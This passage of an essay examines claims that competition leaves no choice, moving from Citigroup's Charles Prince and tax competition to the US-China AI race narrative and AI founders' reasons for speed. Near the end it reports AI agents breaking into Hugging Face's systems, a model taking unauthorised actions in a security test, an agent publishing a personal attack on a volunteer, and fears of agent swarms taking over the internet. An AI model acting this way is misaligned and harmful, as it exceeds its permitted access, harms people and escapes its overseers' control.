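Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations on average. If you picked one participant who had competed and one who had not, the one who had not would behave better about 52 times in 100. Results differed a good deal between designs. By the researchers' strict standard, competition clearly worsened behaviour in four of them and clearly improved it in one. They estimate that a new study using one of these designs at random could plausibly find anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. That range is a good reason not to rely much on the mouse experiment alone.

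Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) use an economic model to argue that intense competition need not change the behavior of profitable suppliers who care about consequences, though it may lower the standards of the most ethical suppliers.

Chief executives have far more to lose than the students and online volunteers who take part in experiments. They also take advice, and have usually reached the top by winning competitions. They answer to a board, which may punish them for acting on their scruples or, after a scandal, for having none. These differences could make competition matter more or less to executives than to students, and we can't determine which from an experiment with a 70-pence prize.

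### Charles Prince and the music

Some executives have admitted that being replaceable did not excuse them. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide huge losses at Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it" (quoted in Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019).

Charles Prince defended himself more firmly. He made his remark about dancing in July 2007, when he was Citigroup's chief executive, in a *Financial Times* interview about the bank's loans to private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies. The terms of these loans had become very generous. Prince conceded that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but said, "We're still dancing." The market for such loans seized up within weeks, and he resigned in November.

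In 2010 Prince explained the remark to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. He said that private equity firms had been driving hard bargains and that no bank could credibly have withdrawn from the business alone. He also told the commission's staff that if a bank had stopped lending for a year or so until the market became more sensible, its bankers would have left and it would have had nobody to do the work when it resumed.

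Prince feared losing staff and future business. Citigroup could probably have survived that, having made a profit of $21.5 billion in 2006. His own position was less secure than the bank's, because a board may dismiss a chief executive whose best people are leaving for competitors. But he was rich enough to lose his job without being ruined.

There is some evidence that Prince meant what he said. Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that at a dinner with regulators in June 2007, Prince asked whether they could order the banks not to take all these risks. Like the Staffordshire potters, he was asking for a rule that would bind his rivals too. But his question counts for little against the industry's record of lobbying. The commission found that the financial industry had reported spending $2.7 billion on lobbying the federal government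 between 1999 and 2008, and much of that effort had gone into resisting tighter rules.

Prince's explanation also covers only a small part of what went wrong at Citigroup. In the third quarter of 2007, the bank wrote down its buyout loans by about $1.4 billion. In the fourth quarter, it wrote down investments tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers, by about $18 billion. Many of these investments were supposedly very safe slices of mortgage securities, of which the bank held about $43 billion. Prince told the commission that he had not known about these holdings until September 2007, which makes it hard for him to argue that competition had forced him to keep them.

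Some of his staff knew more about the mortgage business. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter, told the commission he had found in 2006 that up to 60 per cent of the mortgages Citigroup bought from certain lenders did not meet its own standards. He warned his superiors repeatedly, but the bank kept buying. Applying its standards might have lost it some business, but nobody has shown that doing so would have threatened the bank.

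### What the other banks did

Citigroup's large rivals were lending to private equity firms too. JPMorgan Chase wrote down its buyout loans by about $1.3 billion in the same quarter. This supports Prince to the extent that none of his main competitors had found it easy to stop. They may have feared the same loss of staff and clients, or simply wanted the fees.

In mortgages, however, some banks held back. JPMorgan's managers were wary of the securities that caused heavy losses at Citigroup, and kept few of them. JPMorgan made a record profit of $15.4 billion in 2007, while Citigroup's profit fell to $3.6 billion. Toronto-Dominion, a large Canadian bank, began to leave complex structured products in 2005, partly because its chief executive, Ed Clark, did not think he understood them. Goldman Sachs started cutting its exposure to subprime mortgages at the end of 2006, but partly by selling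 them to its clients, which protected only the firm.

These cases show that a large bank could stay out of the worst of the mortgage business and survive. They are weaker evidence of how restraint usually turns out, because we mostly hear about the banks that survived. Suppose that 20 of 100 banks hold back during a boom. Twelve of them lose so many clients that competitors take them over, and the other eight are still independent when the crash comes. A journalist who interviews those eight will hear that caution works, although 60 per cent of the banks that tried it were taken over. If all 20 had been taken over, only reckless banks would remain, and we might blame greed alone for recklessness that was partly the result of selection.

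Tony Dye's career shows that a firm can lose business by resisting competitive pressure. Dye managed pension money in London and became convinced in the 1990s that shares were far too expensive. He kept his clients' money out of the most fashionable ones, and his firm, Phillips & Drew, fell behind its competitors and lost business. The firm could not wait long enough for prices to fall, and Dye left early in 2000, just before the technology shares he had avoided began to collapse.

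In January 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that "this financial crisis was avoidable". It blamed executives who had ignored warnings and regulators who had not used their powers, including the Federal Reserve, which could have set stricter standards for mortgages. Six of the ten commissioners supported the report. Three of the four dissenters argued that it blamed too many things and paid too little attention to housing bubbles in countries with different rules. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed the US government's housing policy.

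Even if the majority was right that the crisis was avoidable, avoiding it may have required regulators to act or all the banks to hold back together. The finding therefore does not prove that Citigroup could have stopped lending to private equity firms on its own. But it does count against calling the whole crisis fate in Mills's sense, because a handful of officials had the power to tighten the rules and chose not to.

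In the 1980s, many American states made it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, compares firms before and after these laws. After the laws passed, managers paid their workers 1 or 2 per cent more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. The threat of takeover had evidently been restraining them. But the firms could afford the higher wages, so managers who had refused to pay them earlier had been protecting themselves from a buyer more than saving the firm from bankruptcy.

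### Governments that say there is no alternative

Politicians make a similar plea when they say that global markets leave them no alternative. They argue that if a country taxes companies heavily, investors will move their money elsewhere, so the government must cut taxes and then the welfare spending those taxes paid for.

Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond examine how European politicians use this argument in *Globalization, European Integration and the Discursive Construction of Economic Imperatives* (2002). They distinguish politicians who sincerely believe that globalisation limits their choices from those who say so because it helps them win support for an unpopular policy. British ministers under Tony Blair tended to describe globalisation as a fact the country had to adapt to. French politicians more often called it a threat that European integration might protect against. Both countries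 belonged to the same single market, so the difference is hard to explain by economic pressure alone.

Hay and Rosamond also argue that the claim can make itself true. If every government cuts its corporate taxes because it expects the others to, investors will soon have low-tax countries to choose from, and a government that kept its taxes high may start to lose them. This can happen even if the politicians never believed what they were saying. But we cannot tell from speeches how strong the pressure was to begin with. For that, we need to know what happened to taxes and spending.

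The political scientist Duane Swank compared rich democracies over several decades in *Global Capital, Political Institutions, and Policy Change in Developed Welfare States* (2002). He found no general tendency for governments to cut welfare as capital became more mobile; the effect depended on a country's institutions. In countries with proportional representation, strong national unions and benefits for everyone, such as the Nordic ones, welfare states mostly withstood the pressure. Cuts were more likely where power was more dispersed and benefits went mainly to the poor. Some governments therefore had more choice than others under the same pressure, partly because of earlier political decisions.

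Swank and Sven Steinmo found in 2002 that governments with more mobile capital had cut the official rate of corporate tax but had also abolished many deductions. The official rate can therefore fall a long way without a company paying less. For example, a company with a $100 million profit owes $30 million whether it pays 50 per cent after deducting $40 million or 30 per cent with no deductions.

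Later research found stronger signs of competition. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their rates by an average of one percentage point, a government tended to cut its own by about two-thirds of a point. The average official corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to below 24 per cent in the early 2020s. Public social spending in these countries rose from roughly 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 21 per cent in 2022.

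These figures suggest that governments had little room to keep a high headline corporate tax rate but much more room over spending. They do not prove that any particular tax cut was necessary, because governments would also have copied one another if they had merely all believed that low taxes were good for growth. Higher spending does not prove that markets had no effect on welfare either, because populations were ageing and governments might have spent even more without market pressure.

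For *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003), Layna Mosley asked investors what they looked at. Those who bought rich countries' bonds said they cared a great deal about inflation and the size of the deficit, but little about whether a government spent its money on pensions or on roads. Investors examined poorer countries' policies much more closely, because they worried about default. A finance minister in Copenhagen who says that markets rule out generous benefits is therefore less believable than one in a poor country who says the same. In September 2022, bond investors punished Britain for a plan to *cut* taxes, because Liz Truss's government had not explained how it would pay for the cuts.

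A government that wants to escape tax competition can support a common minimum tax. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. Ireland, which charged 12.5 per cent and had attracted many American firms, had gained from the competition that other finance ministers said they could not resist. It held out for several months before joining the agreement.

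### Italy ties its own hands

Italian officials wanted outside pressure, which they called the *vincolo esterno* ("external constraint"), and they helped to create it. Guido Carli, a former governor of the central bank, was treasury minister when Italy negotiated the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the conditions for joining the euro. Countries were supposed to keep their annual deficits to no more than 3 per cent of national income, and Italy's was around 10 per cent. In his memoirs, Carli described European integration as a way to solve problems that Italy had been unable to solve through its ordinary politics. *Italy and EMU as a "Vincolo Esterno"* (Dyson and Featherstone, 1996) shows how the treaty strengthened Carli and other technocrats against party politicians who wanted to keep spending.

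In *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands* (1988), Francesco Giavazzi and Marco Pagano argued that a government with a reputation for inflation could gain credibility by fixing its currency to that of a neighbour with lower inflation. If unions and firms believe that the government can no longer devalue, they will ask for smaller rises in wages and prices. The constraint has to be real, because the promise not to devalue works only if breaking it would harm the government.

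Italian governments cut pensions and raised taxes, including a special "tax for Europe" in 1997, and that year the deficit fell below the 3 per cent limit for joining the euro. Ministers could truthfully tell voters that Italy would have to stay out of the euro without these sacrifices. But Italian negotiators had agreed to that condition, and some had welcomed it precisely because it would limit what voters and parliament could choose.

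In 1989, 88 per cent of those who voted in a referendum supported a stronger European union, and the Italian parliament ratified the treaty by a large majority, so this was not simply a trick played on the public. Still, accepting a constraint on yourself is different from imposing one on others. Carli was very old and died in 1993, and the people who lived with the constraint were mostly other Italians.

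His successors had a much better claim to be under compulsion. In November 2011, investors demanded more than 7 per cent interest to lend to the Italian government, which could no longer print or devalue its own currency. A new government under the economist Mario Monti had to find savings within weeks. Elsa Fornero, the labour minister, began to cry at a press conference as she announced that most pensions would stop rising with prices. She had not designed the euro, and refusing to make any savings might have led to default. But she and her colleagues still had to decide whose pensions to freeze, and within three weeks parliament had changed the plan to protect more of the smaller ones.

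## Who gains when AI development is described as a race?

American officials and executives who say they have no choice but to build AI quickly usually point to China, whereas Italian ministers who said they had no choice could point to a treaty and the interest rate on their bonds. The Americans use a race narrative, which describes AI development as a contest that one side must win, to defend decisions as different as building a data centre and scrapping a safety rule. If that narrative is wrong, many claims of compulsion in the AI industry lose their main premise.

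Critics make three charges against the description of AI development as a race, often without separating them, though each needs its own evidence. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), an article by an American campaign group, calls the race story "a convenient lie for Big Tech". That phrase contains two of the charges, that the companies gain from the story and that they know it is false. Other critics add that the story makes itself true, because American talk of a race frightens China into joining one.

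| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The narrative is false | Chinese plans and budgets aim at something other than reaching superintelligence first | Secret projects, state control of computing power, crash spending on the largest models |
| Its tellers gain from it | They cite China in favour of whatever policy suits their business | They go on citing China when it costs them money |
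| It makes itself true | Chinese leaders speed up in response to what Americans say and do | Chinese leaders would have done the same anyway |

### What companies have asked for in China's name

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, planned to tell Congress in 2018 that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies" if anyone proposed splitting up his company, according to notes photographed while he testified. *US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, follows this argument through several policy debates. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that new antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials signed a similar letter, and the news outlet Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded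 or were linked to. Opponents of privacy rules made the same argument. Zuckerberg warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if they needed people's consent for facial recognition.

This argument wrongly assumes that China leaves its own companies alone. The Chinese government was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its largest technology firms, and writing data protection laws. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the motive may have been to control powerful companies rather than to protect consumers, but an American firm that complained of competing against unregulated rivals was still wrong.

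*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

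The dispute over chips is better evidence that business interests shape these arguments. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, wants tighter limits on selling them advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits misguided and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both companies say that America must win, but each recommends a way to do so that suits its own business.

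Nvidia's case also shows that race talk can hurt the industry. *AI's False Gods* (AI Now Institute, 2025) describes the race as a "double-edged sword" for some firms, because officials who took it seriously closed off a large export market. Some of the people who shaped the export controls were worried about catastrophic risks and did not sell chips or models. Many of them worked at research centres supported by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Critics of the race have backers too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, under a new name.

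None of this makes the narrative false. Suppose a man who sells burglar alarms tells you that thieves have broken into several houses on your street. He would say so whether or not it had happened, so you learn nothing from his claim. If you put the chance of burglaries nearby at 30 per cent before he rang, you should leave it there, not lower it to zero because he earns a commission. To learn more, you would have to ask the neighbours or the police.

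### The missile gap

The United States had a similar argument about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap". In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles to America's 30 by 1960, and 2,000 to America's 130 by 1963. Official intelligence analysts also estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within a few years. Senator John F. Kennedy took up the warning and repeated it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

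President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found very few launch sites, but they had covered only part of the country, and Eisenhower would not reveal the secret flights to prove his point. In August 1960 an American spy satellite returned its first usable film. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had studied more photographs and cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now think there were even fewer. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles, so it was ahead.

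Several people gained from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Kennedy won a very close election, though nobody can say whether the missile gap decided it. The Air Force had a reason to ask for more missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, who gave some of the highest figures, got information from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained. He boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and American alarm made the bluff more believable.

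Lanphier's job gave people a reason to check Symington's numbers, but only the satellite photographs showed that the numbers were wrong. Many people sincerely believed in the missile gap, and some of them had nothing to sell. If the satellites had found 500 missiles, the warning would have been true and Convair would have profited just as much.

The supposed missile gap also helped cause a real arms race. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, but the administration still built 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up. It would certainly have built some of those missiles anyway.

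*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares today's technology lobby with earlier groups that had privileged access to information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. The comparison has limits because AI, as the paper points out, is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its owners are training there. In one respect, though, outsiders know more than Eisenhower did, since Chinese companies publish many of their best models and anyone can download and test them.

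### Is China racing?

The best-known critic of the race narrative is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge. He and Cave distinguished the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). The fiction in the title of his later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), is the story that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance over the world. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He still finds it plausible that a leader in AI could one day make its advantage permanent.

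Chinese policy gives him a good deal of support. American alarm began in 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That is a competitive aim, but it is not a plan to build superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer, and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as it would probably have to do for a crash programme. (The journalist who reported all this is also Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

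Spending is harder to interpret. Transformer notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. American firms are still spending far more, but American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese firms can buy, so low spending on data centres does not prove low ambition.

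The heads of Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have all said they want to build AGI, and their models are good. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. These facts show that Chinese companies compete hard, but not that their government has decided to reach superintelligence first.

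A secret programme is possible but would probably leave signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Chinese AI companies have not stopped publishing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which appeared in October 2026, finds neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. It adds that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

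China is a strong competitor in AI, but on the public evidence its government is not yet racing to superintelligence. An executive who says "we are in a race with China" can cite DeepSeek as evidence. But to argue that a three-month delay would hand the world to the Chinese Communist Party, he needs the much stronger claim that China's government is racing to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's success does not support that.

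### What is a lead good for?

Defenders of the race can reply that, whatever China intends, a government that censors and closely watches its citizens would be more dangerous with the best AI in the world, even if it got there without hurrying. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power. Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, which is a reason to check their argument but not to reject it.

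*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning under the name "dominance doctrine". It holds that AI systems will at some point be able to do most AI research. Progress will then depend on how good a country's AI already is, so the leader will improve fastest and its lead will grow. The leader can use this advantage to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match, and then force or persuade everyone else to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls a reasonable fear. The same paper suggests that AI systems may already be starting to speed up AI research, so the doctrine's first step is plausible.

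As Amadori and colleagues point out, the doctrine assumes that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. This is its weakest step, and Katzke and Futerman gave reasons to doubt it.

Even if the doctrine is right, it supports having a lead, not moving as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it by taking extra time to work on safety. The further behind China is, or the less it hurries, the more time American companies have for that work. Someone who accepts his argument should therefore welcome evidence that China is not racing.

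Many politicians and companies conclude that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted for one such sacrifice, a ten-year ban on American states regulating AI, but Congress did not enact it. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down a great deal, and racing without them makes the country safer overall.

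He rejects the first because rivals copy advances within months. That argument is good for AI as it was in 2025, but it does not answer Aschenbrenner, who expects leads to last once AI does the research. Abiri's third point applies even if leads do last, because a country that had dropped its safety rules would reach the most dangerous stage of development with the fewest means of controlling its systems.

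Safety rules differ in how much they slow developers down. Suppose an American company is 30 weeks ahead of its Chinese rival and releases three models a year, and a new law requires three weeks of testing before each release. If its engineers can work on the next model during the tests, every model comes out three weeks late and the lead shrinks once, to 27 weeks. If they have to stop work during each test, the company falls back nine weeks a year and loses its lead in a little over three years. Someone who says that a safety law would make America lose the race should be able to say which of these cases the law resembles. SB 1047 dealt with testing before release, so its effect might have been much closer to the first case.

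### Could talk of a race start one?

If American talk of an AI race has frightened China into racing, then a narrative that was false at first has become true, and executives who helped spread it are partly responsible for the pressure they now cite.

Some evidence suggests this is happening. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, and then increasingly about China. In October 2022 they restricted China's access to advanced chips. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line says the United States is racing for "global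 dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

One complaint and a trade dispute do not show that Beijing has changed its goal. Each country also influences the other, since the American fear of losing began with a Chinese plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* rightly says only that China may come to feel it has to race if the narrative takes hold.

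The 2026 meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are a better guide to what the two governments wanted. They discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That month Trump also declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and played down calls for a slowdown.

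Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump has rejected global AI regulation, while Xi has called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). After the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

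Xi's call for cooperation does not prove good faith. A country that is behind benefits from slowing the country ahead, so he might have said the same thing while planning to catch up. But as with the alarm salesman, having an interest does not show that he was insincere. The United States could find out by proposing inspections and seeing whether he accepted them. An American president who rejects global rules before making such an offer cannot credibly say that China's refusal leaves him no choice.

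### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Some people in the industry make a broader claim, that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does. The AI Now Institute says that talk of AGI lends the debate "a veneer of inevitability", on the grounds that if one company does not build it, another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. This differs from saying that there is a race, because two racers could agree to stop, whereas if AI is inevitable, there is nobody to make an agreement with. Treating AI as something like the weather is a case of what Young called reification.

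Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it takes responsibility away from everyone who truly believes in it. He objected that there are always people who decide what to build and could decide otherwise. Weizenbaum was describing sincere believers, so he was not accusing anyone of lying. He also did not prove them wrong by pointing out that their belief is comforting, since true beliefs can be comforting too.

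Fifty years later, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, looked for the conditions under which nobody can be held to account for what an AI system does. They sorted passages from 15 papers on AI and unaccountability into themes, along with 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for a wider project, and tried out the resulting list on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One of their 20 themes is "discursive insulation", describing AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond human control. They conclude that such descriptions protect the people behind a system, because if nobody can govern AI, nobody can blame them for failing to.

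The study is better evidence that scholars make this charge than that the charge is correct. Nguyen and colleagues found the theme in 27 passages from the papers but in only 4 from the interviews. They suggest that professionals may not recognise the strategy or may take it for granted. The professionals may also have seldom come across it, or nobody may have asked them about it, since the interviews had a broader purpose. Researchers could test whether talk of inevitability shields anyone from blame by giving two groups the same account of a harmful product, telling only one group that the technology was bound to come, and comparing how much each group blamed the company.

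A company could even try to use *No One to Blame* as an excuse, because the paper argues that in some arrangements nobody can be held accountable "regardless of effort". But Nguyen and colleagues mean that this holds while the arrangement lasts, and people can change it. In the OpenClaw case, an agent with a human-sounding name and its own blog published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. For more than a week, nobody could find out who was running the agent. A rule that every such agent must carry its operator's name would have let the volunteer know at once whom to complain to.

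## Were AI companies unable to slow down?

The volunteer in the OpenClaw case had nobody to complain to because nobody knew who was running the agent, whereas the people who run the leading AI companies are well known. Several founders of these companies have explained in emails and essays why they went ahead with a technology they thought dangerous, and nearly all of these explanations mention competition. In the second half of 2026, two of the companies halted part of their work for weeks at a time, so one can compare what they said about competition with what happened when they paused.

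### What the founders said

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about artificial intelligence. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and added that the project would obviously comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, after Musk sued the company.

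Altman used the replacement argument, along with the claim that Google would be a worse winner, to justify entering a contest he could have stayed out of. He had no AI company in May 2015, and so no customers or staff to lose to Google, and he did not claim that anyone had forced him.

Dario Amodei helped lead OpenAI's work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the reasoning that a company that built AI carefully could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would be if the company did not exist. It would publish safety methods that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract the best people, which would push competitors to copy those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they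 turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

This is the "better me than a worse rival" argument, which holds only if the company's good example outweighs the extra haste the company causes. Amodei gives evidence that practices spread, but he also concedes that leading the field "accelerates" it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still keep much of the benefit that is supposed to justify it.

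The newcomers have not displaced anyone so far. Google still builds some of the strongest models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with it and with each other. Musk, by then a fierce critic of OpenAI, started a fourth company, xAI, in 2023.

Some executives wanted a race. In February 2023 Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing, its search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Charles Prince of Citigroup had said that he was dancing because the music was playing, but Nadella was pleased to have started the race. Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely, so its managers could say that year that a competitor had forced them to act. Nadella could hardly make the same claim, since Microsoft made a profit of about $72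 billion in that financial year and Bing had only a small share of the search market to lose.

### A promise to stop, and why Anthropic dropped it

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train more powerful models unless its safety measures were good enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to stop on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace.

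A promise to stop only matters when stopping would require a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were approaching the level at which it might have applied. However, the company announced the change and gave its reason, which may be right, rather than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it. Even so, the change had a drawback that Kaplan's argument leaves out, which is that rivals now have one less reason to think they could stop too.

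Five months later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

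The statement resembles the Staffordshire potters' petition, but it is more cautious. The potters wanted a law, while the employees wanted someone to make a slowdown possible in case it was needed. The employees who signed have very different amounts of power. A junior engineer cannot slow Anthropic down. But Amodei signed too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the competitive pressure on each of these leaders comes largely from what the others decide.

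The statement also does not claim that a company cannot slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally", which is different from being unable to stop. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

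### September 2026

The first pauses followed accidents. During an internal test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also set its pretraining researchers to work on security and stopped developing new product features for a time, though neither company stopped work altogether.

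On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote in a post that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 per cent, but he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

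Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on AI companies to slow down. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with a single-mindedness that alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

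His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic would do this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to restrain themselves may break antitrust law.
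3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. These might range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei thought most feasible, to a full pause, which he thought hardest.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. that Saturday, and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct though the details needed work. Within nine hours, the heads of four companies that each cite the others as a reason to hurry had publicly said they would prefer a slower race. If they meant it, their situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and each had just received evidence of the others' preferences.

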